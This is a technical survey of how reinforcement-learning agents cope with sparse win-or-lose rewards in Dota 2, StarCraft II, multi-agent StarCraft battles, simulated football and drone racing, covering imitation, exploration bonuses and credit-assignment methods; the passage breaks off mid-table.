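OpenAI first tried training without the shaped reward in a simpler one-on-one game. OpenAI's *More on Dota 2* (2017) describes the original one-on-one agent, which beat top professionals after training on rewards for winning, health and killing blows on creeps. When OpenAI rewarded an agent only for winning or losing, training was "an order of magnitude slower" and stalled for a while partway through. This agent reached a TrueSkill rating of 70, a semi-professional level, compared with 90 for the best agent with shaping.

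OpenAI (2018) estimated that the original model needed only about 8 petaflop/s-days, so a tenfold slowdown was practical. The same slowdown would have increased Rerun's compute from 150 petaflop/s-days to 1,500, about twice what OpenAI Five used. The 1,500 figure is a guess, because one experiment in a smaller game doesn't establish how large the slowdown would be with five players.

In April 2019, nadipity wrote that the team had not yet tried this in the five-player game. Berner and colleagues later did so on a small scale. They used a horizon of one hour, so the result still counted for almost half its value at the start of a 45-minute match. To their surprise, the agent reached a rating of 155 and consistently beat a hand-written program rated at about 100. It needed much more play than an agent trained with the shaped reward.

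Jaderberg and colleagues' Quake agent learned nothing from match results, but it had a discount factor of 0.99 and probably drew most of its early matches. In Dota 2, the creeps attack the enemy base whatever the heroes do, so even beginners' matches are likely to produce a winner. The Dota 2 agent trained only on match results coordinated its fights well near the end of a match but played less effectively at the beginning, when its actions were furthest in time from the only reward.

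## StarCraft II: starting from recorded human games

Dota 2's creeps attack regardless of what the players do, but StarCraft II has no equivalent. If neither player attacks, the match ends in a draw and a reward for winning stays at zero. The best-known StarCraft II agent, AlphaStar, got past this problem by first learning to imitate recorded games between people.

### The full game and its two rewards

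Vinyals, Ewalds and colleagues (2017) released a research version of *StarCraft II*, which DeepMind developed with the game's publisher, Blizzard. Each player starts with a base and a few workers, which collect minerals and gas. The player spends these on buildings and combat units, and scouts to find out what the opponent is doing. A player wins by destroying all the opponent's buildings. At each step, the player can choose from about 100 million actions. The game includes ten levels of scripted opponent, and the top three cheat by getting extra resources or seeing more of the map.

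The 2017 release offered both the usual outcome reward and a reward equal to the change in the Blizzard score, a running total of the player's unspent resources, upgrades, units and buildings. Mining raises this score, and losing units or buildings lowers it. Spending leaves it unchanged because the score also counts what the player bought.

Vinyals and colleagues trained three kinds of neural network with each reward against the easiest opponent. They ran each method 100 times with different settings, and each run covered more than six years of play. None of the agents learned to win a single game.

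With the outcome reward, the most successful agent learned only to avoid losing. It played Terran, one of the game's three races, whose buildings can fly. The agent flew its buildings out of the opponent's reach and kept them there until the match ended in a tie after 30 minutes. The tie earned a reward of 0 instead of the −1 for a loss, which was the best result the agent had found.

Most agents trained on the Blizzard score learned only to leave their workers mining and built nothing. Mining earns reward immediately, but random orders disrupt it. In a smaller test that involved only collecting resources, random play gathered 12 units on average, the best trained agent 3,978 and a top human player 7,566. Leaving the workers alone is therefore a large improvement on random play.

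The Blizzard score also rewards the agent for its wealth at the end of the match rather than for winning, because the changes in score, ignoring discounting, add up to the final score minus the initial one. The change in score is close to potential-based shaping, which leaves the best policy unchanged when added to the reward for winning, but these agents received the change in score instead of that reward.

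### Fewer decisions per match

*On Reinforcement Learning for Full-length Game of StarCraft* (Pang, Liu and colleagues, 2018) shortened the delay by splitting the agent into two levels. Every eight seconds, a controller chooses one of two sub-policies, one for running the base and one for fighting. The chosen sub-policy acts once a second. The controller's reward for its choice is the sum of the sub-policy's rewards over those eight seconds.

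The sub-policies choose among macro-actions, which are short sequences of ordinary actions, such as selecting a worker, ordering a building and sending the worker back to the mine. Pang and colleagues searched expert replays for sequences that occurred often and wrote code to carry them out. If each of three actions has a one-in-ten chance of being right, random play completes the sequence once in 1,000 attempts, whereas it picks a macro-action from a list of ten once in ten attempts.

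A match could last up to 15 minutes. The table shows how many decisions each kind of player makes in that time and how much the result would count at the first decision. The discount factor of 0.99 is chosen here for illustration.

| Player | Decisions in 15 minutes | Weight of the result at the start |
|---|---|---|
| Agents of 2017 | about 2,500 | 10⁻¹¹ |
| Sub-policy, if chosen throughout | 900 | 0.0001 |
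| Controller | about 112 | 0.32 |

The controller also has to divide the credit for a win among far fewer choices. The marine capture-the-flag teams that trained a policy to choose among ready-made behaviours relied on the same effect.

Pang and colleagues trained their agents on a single machine with four GPUs, starting with weak opponents and moving up to level 7, the strongest that does not cheat. They simplified the game a good deal. The agent played one race against one other on a small map, built only two kinds of combat unit and never opened a second base. They compared three fighting sub-policies over 100 games per level:

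| Fighting sub-policy | Level 2 | Level 5 | Level 7 | Level 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed rule: attack a list of places | 99% | 95% | 78% | 60% |
| Neural network | 99% | 39% | 66% | 41% |
| Network that can also use the rule | 100% | 100% | 93% | 43% |

The fixed rule did so well because winning depended mostly on building an army quickly, which the agent still had to learn. Many of the network's failures were ties, in which it had beaten the enemy army but failed to find a hidden building.

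At low difficulty levels, agents trained on the win-or-lose reward did about as well as agents trained on a hand-made reward that added points for workers, buildings and army size. The 2017 agents had failed with the same win-or-lose reward, so macro-actions probably made the difference by making the first wins easier to achieve. An agent with macro-actions but no controller was also nearly as good as one with both at these levels. At level 7, the agent without a controller ended up clearly weaker, and the win-or-lose reward gave relatively poor results, as one would expect when wins are rarer.

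The Blizzard score did not always rise and fall with the win rate, especially at low levels. Pang and colleagues explain that an agent trying to raise its score may pass up a chance to attack the enemy base and so miss its best opportunity to win.

### Imitating 971,000 games

AlphaStar plays the full game without these simplifications. In *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues (2019) trained it on the outcome reward with no discounting. They expected random exploration to fail. For example, an agent that has learned to fight with ground units would have to give precise orders over thousands of steps to build aircraft and use them well. Until it could do both, every attempt with aircraft would make it play worse, so it would go back to ground units.

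Training therefore began with imitation. The team collected 971,000 replays by players in the top 22% and trained a network for each race to predict what the player did next. They then trained these networks further on 16,000 games won by very strong players. In Protoss-versus-Protoss matches, this second stage raised the win rate against the level 7 opponent from 87% to 96%. On Blizzard's public server, the imitating agents ranked above 84% of human players before any reinforcement learning.

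SPLASH, the method tested on robot boats, used recorded games to infer a reward. AlphaStar instead copies the moves in them, which solves the problem of getting a first reward. Two agents trained this way build armies and attack each other, and fewer than 1% of the human games in the 2017 collection ended in a tie. Nearly every match should therefore produce a +1 or a −1 from the start of reinforcement learning.

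Imitation does not make it much easier to tell which action won the match. In 2017, a network trained on 800,000 replays to predict the winner did no better than chance in the first two minutes and was right 65% of the time after 15 minutes. It saw only one moment of the game, from one player's view, so a better predictor is possible. But a value function with this accuracy does little to help judge an early move.

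### Staying close to human play

Reinforcement learning can quickly erase what an agent learned by imitation. If the agent loses a few games with aircraft, it may stop building them and never learn how to use them. AlphaStar has two safeguards against this.

One is a penalty for drifting from the imitated policy. It uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how much two sets of probabilities differ. If p(a) is the imitated policy's probability for action a and q(a) is the current policy's, the divergence is

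Σ p(a) · ln(p(a) / q(a)), summed over all actions.

Suppose people build aircraft in 5% of the games that reach a certain position. If the agent lowers this to 1%, the divergence is 0.04. At 0.01% it is 0.26, and it grows without limit as the probability approaches zero. The agent can therefore shift toward other strategies, but the penalty grows as it abandons one that people use.

The other safeguard is a set of extra rewards for following a human strategy. Before a match, the program may draw a strategy from a human replay. This consists of the first 20 units and buildings the player made, in order, and a list of everything that appeared during the game. The agent then earns rewards according to how closely it follows the strategy:

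- For the order, the measure is the edit distance, the number of insertions, deletions and replacements that turn one sequence into the other. If the human made two workers, a supply depot and a barracks, and the agent left out one worker, the distance is 1.
- For the list, the measure is the number of entries that differ.

Each of these rewards is active only a quarter of the time and has its own value function. An agent told to build aircraft is rewarded for building them even while it still loses with them, so it gets the practice it needs to start winning. In other training matches, and later against people, the agent chose its own strategy.

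### Credit for good moves in lost games

AlphaStar's learning algorithm also reduces the noise in the outcome reward by giving the value function both players' observations during training. If an agent attacks a base that turns out to be strongly defended, the defeat looks like bad luck or bad play from the agent's observations alone, but a value function that also receives the opponent's observations can predict it. In a test against fixed opponents, agents trained with this information won 82% of their games, compared with 22% for agents trained without it. The policy never receives information about the opponent's hidden units, so the agent doesn't need it to play.

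A further change, the upgoing policy update, keeps later mistakes from counting against good moves. It follows the actual course of the match until an action is worse than the value function predicted, then uses the estimated value instead of the final result. Suppose one move raises the expected result from 0 to 0.2, and the next move loses the game. The good move gets a multiplier of −1 with the full return, but +0.2 with the upgoing update. Adding this update raised the win rate in the same test from 73% to 82%.

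### A league of opponents

Plain self-play can go round in circles in StarCraft II, because strategy A may beat B and B beat C while C beats A. An agent that trains only against its latest version can forget how to beat an older one. Vinyals and colleagues therefore saved copies of their agents during training and kept them as opponents. The resulting league grew to almost 900 players. It resembles the population of Quake agents, except that its members have different tasks:

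- **Main agents**, one for each race, try to beat everyone. They play 35% of their matches against current main agents, 50% against saved players from the whole league, and the rest mostly against players they have forgotten how to beat.
- **Main exploiters**, also one for each race, look for weaknesses in the current main agents.
- **League exploiters**, two for each race, look for strategies that no player in the league can beat.

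Each time main exploiters add a copy of themselves to the league, they return to the policy trained to imitate human games. League exploiters do this a quarter of the times they add a copy. Both kinds of agent therefore keep restarting from human play throughout training.

A main agent plays a saved opponent with probability proportional to (1 − x)ᵖ, where x is its chance of beating that opponent and p sets how strongly it favours hard opponents. If p = 2 and it beats three opponents 90%, 50% and 20% of the time, it would play them in 1%, 28% and 71% of its matches. This forces it to fix its weaknesses, but an agent that always loses learns little from the results. Struggling agents therefore use x(1 − x), which is highest for opponents they beat half the time.

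Each of the 12 agents trained for 44 days on 32 of Google's tensor processing units (TPUs), or about 17,000 TPU-days in total. The final agents reached Grandmaster, the highest rank on the public server, with all three races and were rated above 99.8% of ranked players. They played under anonymous accounts, with limits on how fast they could act. Each final agent played only 30 games, so the test did not show whether people who played AlphaStar repeatedly could learn to exploit it.

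### How much the human games mattered

Vinyals and colleagues measured the value of the human data in a smaller experiment with one map, one race and only main agents. They rated the agents with a version of the Elo system in which a player that does nothing scores 0.

| Player | Rating |
|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning without human data | 149 |
| Easiest built-in opponent | 418 |
| Level 7 built-in opponent | 603 |
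| Imitation alone | 936 |
| Imitation, then reinforcement learning | 1,020 |
| The same, with the penalty for drifting | 1,400 |
| The same, with sampled human strategies | 1,540 |

Without human data, the agent stayed well below the easiest scripted opponent, much like the agents of 2017. Starting from imitation accounts for most of the difference. Human games also helped throughout the rest of training, since reinforcement learning added 464 points with the penalty that kept the agent close to human play, but only 84 without it.

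The league mattered less on this scale. Adding both kinds of exploiter raised the main agent's rating from 1,540 to 1,824, although a rating against a fixed set of opponents may understate the exploiters' contribution.

The score of 149 does not rule out learning from scratch. Each agent in this experiment trained for at most ten billion steps, which the full system would process in a little over two days. The agent without human data also had no series of easier opponents or shorter games to help it get its first wins.

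### What imitation costs

The method needs many recorded games, and Vinyals and colleagues acknowledge that it suits only problems where these exist. Fifty were enough for the robot boats, but only because the imitating policy chose among ready-made behaviours, whereas AlphaStar had to learn every click. People also had to decide what to record about a strategy, and they used their knowledge of StarCraft to settle on opening moves and unit types.

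Imitation also pulls the agent towards human habits. As long as the penalty for differing from human play applies, the agent will favour a winning style that no human uses only if the better results outweigh the penalty. This pull was sometimes welcome. AlphaStar's interface let it select units anywhere on the map more freely than people can, but it seemed not to exploit this, which Vinyals and colleagues attribute to its training on human games. They did not test whether removing the penalty late in training would have made AlphaStar stronger.

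The bachelor's thesis *Applying supervised and reinforcement learning methods to create neural-network-based agents* (Opanowicz, 2021) gives a hint from a much smaller experiment. It used the same method on one computer with one GPU in about ten days. The agent imitated 18,000 replays from a single map and then trained against built-in opponents, with small extra rewards for collecting resources and destroying enemy units and buildings. The table shows its average win rate against the three races. "Hard" is the fifth of the ten difficulty levels.

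| Training | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation alone | 63% | 20% | 2% |
| Then rewards, mixed with further imitation | 95% | 50% | 15% |
| Then rewards, with a KL penalty (first version) | 95% | 56% | 9% |
| Then rewards, with a KL penalty (second version) | 98% | 64% | 4% |

All three kinds of reinforcement learning helped. The agent without the penalty was the least stable in training, but it found the most unusual strategy, an early attack with waves of about ten basic soldiers, and won the most games against the Hard opponents. This is only weak evidence that the penalty discourages unusual play, because this agent trained against just one Easy opponent, while the other two trained against a mixture of Easy and Medium ones.

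### Full-game StarCraft since AlphaStar

*A Survey on Self-play Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (2024) lists three later studies that refined league training, and Opanowicz mentions two AlphaStar-like projects that used less computing power but covered only matches between players of the same race. As of late 2026, no published agent appears to have reached Grandmaster level in the full game without human recordings. Plaat still presents AlphaStar, which started from human games, as the main example of learning in StarCraft.

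Several recent agents start from human knowledge in another way, by getting their plans from large language models, which were presumably trained on a lot of text about StarCraft strategy. In *JEV-Star* (2026), an agent that planned with OpenAI's GPT-6 won all four of its completed matches against opponents that do not cheat, two of them at level 7, and lost its one match at level 8, where the opponent sees more of the map. Without GPT-6, the agent failed to win within 20 minutes. Five matches are too few to estimate a win rate, and AlphaStar had already won 96% of its games against level 7 after its imitation stage alone. *LLMs Are Not Good Strategists, Yet Memory-Enhanced Agency Boosts Reasoning* (2026) tested its agent only at levels 5 and 6.

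Language models are also weak at the older StarCraft: Brood War. *Brood War Bench* (Swerdlow) had them play one another directly and found none above beginner level. *StarSkirmish Bench v0.2* (McPheeters, 2026) gave each model an hour to write a program that plays the game. The best model's programs won 7% of their games against three of the strongest programs written by people.

*Modular Architecture for StarCraft II with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) used self-play in the full game, but it combined learned parts with hand-written ones and, according to Opanowicz, beat the built-in opponents only under restricted conditions. Training without human games has gone further in other strategy games. The Generals.io agent of Straka and colleagues, which never imitated people, won 82.5% of its 1,147 games during its ranked period. In October 2026, Voss reported in *Warcraft III AI Beaten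 by Self-Play RL on One Desktop* that a self-play agent for that game, which also has bases and armies, won 90% of its games against a scripted opponent that sees the whole map and collects double income.

Like the Generals.io agent, the Warcraft III agent had help finding its first wins. The training program kept adjusting the scripted opponent's income so that the agent won about half its games. The agent also received the game state as numbers instead of reading it from the screen, which made training on one desktop computer practical. Beating one scripted opponent is a much lower standard than the one AlphaStar met, but adjusting the opponent's income would be easy to try in StarCraft II, where the strongest built-in opponents already receive extra resources.

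## StarCraft skirmishes and simulated football: exploration bonuses and divided team rewards

AlphaStar needed to learn from 971,000 human games to get past the search for its first wins. Researchers who study that search directly, or how to divide credit within a team, mostly use games much smaller than a full StarCraft match. Short StarCraft battles and simulated football are two of the most common.

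### The two test beds

The StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge (SMAC), which Samvelyan and colleagues released in 2019, is a set of battles in StarCraft II without bases or workers. Each unit on one side is a separate player that sees only its surroundings, and the game's built-in script controls the other side. The map 3m has three marines on each side. On 2m_vs_1z, two marines fight one zealot, and on 3s_vs_5z, three stalkers fight five zealots. The team usually receives a dense reward for damage and kills as well as for winning. In the sparse setting, it is rewarded only for the result.

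Google Research Football also has a denser reward for moving the ball forward and a sparser one for goals alone. Experiments with several learning players often use short drills such as Pass and Shoot, again with scripted opponents.

The opponents do not learn, and all the learning players share the same goal. This removes one difficulty of competitive games, which is that opponents improve. The players must still find rewards, and the learning algorithm must still work out how much each player contributed to them. Most methods also let the algorithm use every player's observations during training, although each player must later act on its own.

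QMIX, a widely used algorithm for teams, won 97.9% of its battles on 3m after training on the dense reward and none after training on the sparse one. Liu, Jain and colleagues (2021) report these figures in *Cooperative Exploration for Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, where they tried to close the gap with better exploration.

### Bonuses for rarely visited states

A common exploration bonus for reaching an unfamiliar state is

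b(s) = β / √N(s),

where N(s) is the number of visits to state s so far and β sets the size of the bonus. With β = 1, the first visit earns 1 point and the hundredth 0.1. The player therefore has a reason to go somewhere new before it has found any of the game's own rewards. As the bonus shrinks, those rewards gradually take over. When states are continuous, as positions in StarCraft are, the program groups similar states and counts visits to each group.

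The number of joint states grows exponentially with the number of players in a team. Liu and colleagues give the example of Push-Box, where two players on a grid have to push a heavy box to a wall. On a 15 × 15 grid, each player and the box can be in any of 225 cells, which makes 225³, or about 11.4 million, states. With five players there would be about 130 trillion. If nearly every state is new, nearly every state earns the same exploration bonus, so the bonus no longer guides the players toward some states over others.

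The reward in Push-Box depends only on the box, which has just 225 possible positions. A bonus for new joint states rewards the players as much for wandering around an untouched box as for moving it. The players also have to push in the same direction at the same time, which they rarely do when they explore independently. Q-learning with a count-based bonus did not solve the task in three million steps, which is too few to visit every state.

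### Exploring a few numbers at a time

Cooperative multi-agent exploration (CMAE), the method of Liu and colleagues, looks for unfamiliar values of a few numbers in the state instead of unfamiliar whole states. It works as follows:

1. The program starts with each number in the state by itself, such as the box's column, and counts how often each value occurs.
2. It measures how evenly the players have explored each number by the normalised entropy, which is 1 if all values are equally common and close to 0 if one value dominates.
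3. It picks a number at random, with a preference for those that the players have explored unevenly.
4. From a sample of stored states, it chooses the one whose value for that number is rarest. This state becomes a goal for the whole team.
5. A separate set of exploration policies trains on a bonus for reaching the goal.
6. From time to time, the program adds combinations of two numbers, then three, built on those it has already picked.

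Suppose a door with four positions has been in one of them 97% of the time and in each of the others 1%. Its normalised entropy is 0.12. If the only alternative is a number with an entropy of 1, the program picks the door 71% of the time.

The players that Liu and colleagues finally test learn from the game's own reward, without the bonus, using everything the exploration policies have recorded. The exploration policies' share of the moves falls to zero during training. Huang and Ontañón's action guidance in MicroRTS separates the two rewards in the same way, but its guide learns from a hand-made reward, while CMAE's exploration policies learn from goals that the program picks.

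A shared goal helps players explore even in a very simple game. Two players who each pick at random from ten actions need about 519 steps on average to try all 100 combinations. If they agree on an untried combination at each step, they need 100.

CMAE solved Push-Box and two tasks with doors and switches every time, while none of the four comparison methods solved any of them. These tasks suit CMAE well because they depend heavily on single numbers, such as the box's position or the state of a door. In SMAC, the state lists the position, health, shield and type of every unit. On 3m, that is about 30 numbers, which can be combined in about a billion ways, so Liu and colleagues considered only combinations of up to three numbers. The table gives the percentage of battles won, averaged over five training runs.

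| Method | 3m, sparse | 2m_vs_1z, sparse | 3s_vs_5z, sparse | 3s_vs_5z, dense |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| QMIX | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 75.0 |
| QMIX with count bonus | 11.7 | 19.8 | 0.0 | 78.1 |
| Weighted QMIX | 2.7 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 92.2 |
| Weighted QMIX with count bonus | 11.5 | 19.4 | 0.0 | 95.3 |
| CMAE (with QMIX) | 47.7 | 44.3 | 0.0 | 81.3 |

CMAE's lead on the first two maps is probably real, but its size is uncertain. Its results on 3m had a standard deviation of 35 points between runs, so the gap to the next best method is only about two standard errors. CMAE's success rate there fell to 25.4% when Liu and colleagues removed the separate exploration policies, and to 9.4% when it explored whole states. Exploring only a few of the state's numbers at a time therefore seems to matter most.

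With the dense reward, every method reached a success rate of about 98% on 3m. On 3s_vs_5z, the only way to win is to scatter the zealots and fight them one at a time, and no method learned this tactic with the sparse reward. Reaching states with unusual positions or health values does not by itself lead to a tactic that takes many coordinated steps.

*Credit Assignment and Focused Exploration for Sparse-reward Multi-agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Han, Dastani and Wang, 2026) introduces Influence Scope of Agents (ISA), an algorithm that limits each player's exploration to the parts of the state that player can influence. ISA identifies these parts, called the player's scope, by measuring how strongly each player's actions and each part of the state depend on one another. A marine's scope might include its own position and the health of an enemy within range, but not the position of a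 teammate across the map.

ISA uses the same scopes to divide credit, giving each player credit for changes it could have influenced. Han and colleagues report that ISA significantly outperformed the best existing methods on various sparse-reward tasks. The approach depends on players having different scopes. If every player can push the same box, the box's position is in all their scopes, and the algorithm still has to determine who moved it.

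### Shared rewards and local rewards

The simplest way to reward a team is to give every player the same amount. *Feedback Attribution and Representation Geometry* (Pais and Higgins, 2026) describes this as routine, although it ignores what each player contributed. The opposite is a local reward, which depends only on each player's own results. OpenAI Five's team spirit setting mixed the two, moving from mostly individual to fully shared rewards during training.

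Le and Ta (2026), in *Explicit Credit Assignment through Local Rewards and Dependence Graphs*, compared shared and local rewards in two scenarios of level-based foraging, a grid game in which players collect food and some items need several players at once. With shared rewards, the players learned to cooperate in both scenarios, but the noise from teammates' rewards grew with team size. With local rewards, they learned faster in the larger team but settled on poor policies where they had to cooperate. A football player rewarded only for its own goals has a similar problem, because it gains nothing by passing to a teammate in a better position.

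Their own method counts a teammate's reward only from the moment the player could have influenced it. If two foragers are so far apart that neither can affect the other within ten steps, the method leaves each one's next ten rewards out of the other's return and counts the later ones. This lowers the theoretical bound on the amount of data needed by a factor equal to the number of players if they never affect one another, but does not lower it if every player always affects all the others.

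The program has to learn which players can affect which teammates. It trains one network to predict a player's action from that player's own situation, and another that is also given a teammate's situation before and after the action. If the second network predicts the action clearly better, the action must have affected the teammate. The table shows the average reward over the middle half of the results from six foraging scenarios, for two versions of PPO.

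| Reward | Independent PPO | PPO with a shared value function |
|---|---|---|
| Local | 0.66 | 0.58 |
| Shared | 0.68 | 0.77 |
| Le and Ta's method | 0.89 | 0.85 |

The method did not improve results in SMAClite, a lightweight version of SMAC. Le and Ta suggest that their networks detect the effects of actions but may miss the influence of a player's position or condition. Their method also needs a separate reward for each player, so it cannot divide a single reward for winning among the players.

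### What the team would have earned without one player's action

A difference reward does start from the team's reward. It pays a player the amount by which its action changed the total:

Dᵢ = G − G₋ᵢ,

where G is the team's reward and G₋ᵢ is what the team would have earned if player i had done nothing.

Suppose the team earns one point for each point of damage. Marines A and B each do 6 points of damage to different enemies while C stands idle. The team earns 12, and a shared reward would give each marine 12. Without A's shot, the team would have earned 6, so A's difference reward is 12 − 6 = 6. B also gets 6, and C gets 0.

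Now suppose A and B both shoot at an enemy with only 6 points of health left. The team earns 6 and would still have earned 6 if only one of them had shot, so both players get 0. Although somebody had to shoot this enemy, rewards of 0 give each player the right incentive, because either could have added 6 points by shooting at another enemy.

Player i's actions do not affect G₋ᵢ, so any change in them that raises Dᵢ raises the team's reward by the same amount. Kim, Chowdhary and colleagues (2022) call this agreement between the two rewards factoredness in *Disentangling Successor Features for Coordination in Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning*. They contrast it with learnability, which is how much a player's reward depends on its own actions relative to its teammates' actions. Shared and difference rewards are both perfectly factored, but a shared reward has low learnability in a large team,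 and a difference reward is usually much easier to learn from.

G₋ᵢ is hard to find. A program could replay a single shot in the simulator without one marine, but it would have to replay the rest of the match to measure the effect on the result. A single action also seldom changes who wins, so nearly all difference rewards would be zero. Practical methods compare estimated values rather than results. Counterfactual multi-agent policy gradients (COMA) compare the estimate for the player's actual action with the average over the actions it might have taken. If the team's estimated chance of winning is 30% after a player's wrong turn and 55% on average over its possible turns, the player's credit is −0.25.

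COMA needs a network that can value any combination of the players' actions, which is hard to train for large teams. Kim and colleagues instead describe the future with a list of features and calculate a state's value as a weighted sum of how much of each feature the team can expect. For each player, the program learns what share of each feature to attribute to that player. Suppose three features contribute 0.4, 0.3 and 0.1 to the team's value, and the player's shares are 1, 0 and 0.5. The rest of the team accounts for 0.3 + 0.05 = 0.35 of the total 0.8, which leaves 0.45 as the player's credit.

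Kim and colleagues' tests included SMAC and a grid version of capture the flag with five and seven players a side. They report better results and shorter training than existing methods, and found their method most promising in tasks with many players. However, each player's share of the team reward is only an estimate. The program adjusts the shares to make each player's value depend mainly on its own behaviour, but doesn't check them against what would have happened without that player.

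### Splitting the value function

Value decomposition divides the team's estimated value without calculating anyone's contribution directly. Each player i has its own network, which gives a score Qᵢ for each of its actions based on what it has observed. Value-decomposition networks (VDN), an early version, add up the scores:

Q_team = Q₁ + Q₂ + … + Qₙ.

The program trains this sum by Q-learning on the team's reward, which also adjusts each player's score. If the team tends to do better when a certain player attacks, that player's score for attacking rises over many battles, even though there are no individual rewards.

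QMIX replaces the sum with a neural network that can combine the players' scores in more complicated ways, provided that raising one player's score never lowers the team's estimated value. The players can then maximise that value without communicating, because each only has to choose its own highest-scoring action.

The condition also limits what QMIX can represent. In Push-Box, suppose the team earns 1 point if both players push left or both push right, and 0 otherwise. If the first player's score is higher for left than for right, QMIX must assign left at least as high a team value as right, whatever the second player does. But when the second player pushes right, the team earns 0 if the first player pushes left and 1 if the first player pushes right. If the first player's score is higher for right, the same problem arises when the second player pushes left. No set of individual scores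 fits this game, because the best action for each player depends on what the other does at that moment.

QMIX divides the value among the players at each step, but it relies on ordinary value learning to carry a late reward back to earlier steps. When the reward comes only at the end of a battle, QMIX has to assign credit across players and across time steps at once.

### Dividing the reward over time and players

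RUDDER moves a single player's late reward to the steps that seem to have contributed to it, and several methods do the same for teams. One of them, AREL (Xiao, Ramasubramanian and Poovendran, 2022), uses an attention network, which learns how much weight to give other steps and players when evaluating a particular one. It mainly divides the reward over time and does little to separate the players' contributions.

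In *STAS*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues divide each step's reward among the players using the Shapley value, a rule from game theory. Each player's share is the amount they add when they join the team, averaged over every order in which the players could join one at a time.

Suppose a team earns 6 points for a capture, which takes player A and at least one of two helpers, B and C. If the players join in the order A, B, C, the capture becomes possible when B joins, so B gets all 6 points. In the order A, C, B, C gets them. In the other four orders, A joins after at least one helper and gets the 6 points. The Shapley values are the averages over all six orders, which are 4 for A and 1 each for B and C. Difference rewards would give A 6 points and the helpers nothing, because the team could have made the capture with only one helper. Shapley values always add up to the team's reward, while difference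 rewards often do not.

The players on a team of 11 can join in about 40 million different orders, so STAS samples random groups of teammates instead. It estimates what a player adds to a group by masking everyone outside the group in the attention network. In a test with three players, five samples worked best and three were nearly as good. But the network trains only on real games with the full team, and only to make the estimated rewards add up to the final return. The training data doesn't show what a smaller group would have earned, so the estimates may differ from the true Shapley values.

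Chen and colleagues tested STAS in a game in which two players must open doors for each other to reach a treasure and receive all rewards at the end. After 30,000 episodes, the STAS players reached the treasure about 90% of the time. An earlier method based on Shapley values succeeded 65% of the time, and COMA never did. STAS also did best in simple tasks with 3, 6 and 15 players. None of the comparison methods divided the reward over time, so the tests do not show how much of the gain came from dividing it among the players.

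### TAR² and its guarantee

Kapoor, Tessera and colleagues (2025), in *TAR2*, built on AREL and STAS. Their method, Temporal-Agent Reward Redistribution (TAR²), splits the team's return R twice, first among the time steps and then among the players at each step. Player i receives

rᵢ,ₜ = uᵢ,ₜ · wₜ · R,

where wₜ is the share of step t and uᵢ,ₜ is player i's share of that step. The step shares add up to 1, and so do the players' shares within each step. For two players and a return of 10, the division might look like this:

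| Step | Step's share | A's share of the step | A receives | B receives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 2 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 5.6 | 1.4 |
| 3 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| Total | 1.0 | | 6.7 | 3.3 |

The network that divides the team reward receives the episode's outcome as input, so it can treat a pass that led to a goal differently from a similar pass that did not. It also learns to infer each player's action from the observations before and after it, which helps it distinguish what each player did. The players then train on their individual rewards with a version of PPO for teams.

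Kapoor and colleagues argue that this division leaves the best policies unchanged. They define each player's potential as the total reward it has received so far. Without discounting, each step's reward is then the change in potential, the form the potential-based shaping theorem requires.

The argument has a gap because the theorem needs a potential that depends only on the current state, and this one depends on the final return, which isn't known until the episode ends. The potential also isn't zero at the end, when it equals the player's whole share of the return, which the player can influence. Suppose one way of playing earns the team 10 points, of which player A receives half, and another earns 9, of which A receives 80%. A gets 5 points from the first and 7.2 from the second, so it prefers the play that is worse for the team. Adding the team's full reward to A's share, as the proof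 does, gives 15 and 16.2, so A still prefers the second.

A second proof states that each player's gradient keeps its direction and changes only in size, which is true if the player's share of the return is the same in every episode. If the share varies, episodes in which it is large count for more, and the direction can change. A revised version, *Redistributing Rewards Across Time and Agents for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025), stresses that a separate calculation makes the shares add up to the team's reward however inaccurate the network is. That property alone does not close the gap, because the shares in the example also add up to the team's reward.

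Kapoor and colleagues tested TAR² on three SMAClite battles and three football drills. It earned the highest rewards in all six, with STAS generally ahead of AREL. Dividing the return equally among all steps and players stopped helping early on, and AREL's performance collapsed in some football drills. In football, TAR² matched or beat agents that received dense rewards immediately. Learning was slower or less stable when the researchers removed the information about how the episode ended, the prediction of actions or the rule that shares add up to 1.

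These tests measured rewards rather than wins, and their sparse reward was less sparse than SMAC's own. Kapoor and colleagues added up the usual dense rewards during each episode and gave each team the total at the end. A team that did a lot of damage but lost still received more than one that did none, so even teams early in training had useful returns to divide.

### Ranking episodes instead of dividing them

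Abboud and Gal's method, ARMS, learns a dense reward by ranking stretches of play. It requires only that the new rewards put episodes in the same order as the old ones, even if the totals differ.

In Abboud and Gal's path-finding tests, players on a 20 × 20 grid earned small rewards for following a route but received them only every 10, 20 or 30 steps. ARMS had no advantage when the rewards came immediately, but its lead generally grew with the delay. With a 20-step delay and teams of 16 or 32, it also learned faster than a method that used a potential-based reward for getting closer to the goal. It did this even though it compared stretches of only 16 steps, some of which contained no reward.

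These tests gave each player its own reward, so they show that ranking can provide feedback between rewards, but not that it can divide a team's reward among the players.

### When there is nothing to divide

All these methods need some reward. If a team has never won and the return is always zero, every share in TAR² is zero, STAS learns to predict zero for every player at every step, and ARMS finds only ties.

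A reward of −1 for each defeat would not solve the problem for a team that always loses. TAR² would divide the −1 among the players and steps, but with no wins to compare, the network could meet its training target equally well with almost any division, so some actions would look better than others for no good reason. The division cannot guide learning until the team has at least a few better results, and on sparse 3s_vs_5z neither count-based bonuses nor CMAE produced a policy that won even once in testing.

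## Drone racing and fighting games: learning from wins and losses alone

Competition can produce the varied results a learner needs, because one of two equally bad players usually does a little better than the other. Two studies disagree less than they seem to about how far this helps. Learning programs for the game Street Fighter could not make good use of a reward for winning alone. Small drones that trained by racing each other for a sparse reward beat drones trained on dense rewards, but they did not learn from wins and losses alone either.

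### A reward at every gate

Pasumarti, Bianchi and Loquercio (2025), in *Agile Flight Emerges from Multi-Agent Competitive Racing*, trained pairs of simulated quadrotors, which are drones with four propellers, to race through a circuit of gates. Each drone has its own policy and value function, and both learn at the same time by PPO. Fifty times a second, the policy receives the drone's own motion and the positions of the next two gates and the opponent, and sets the thrust and the rate of rotation. The reward adds up these terms:

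| Event | Reward |
|---|---|
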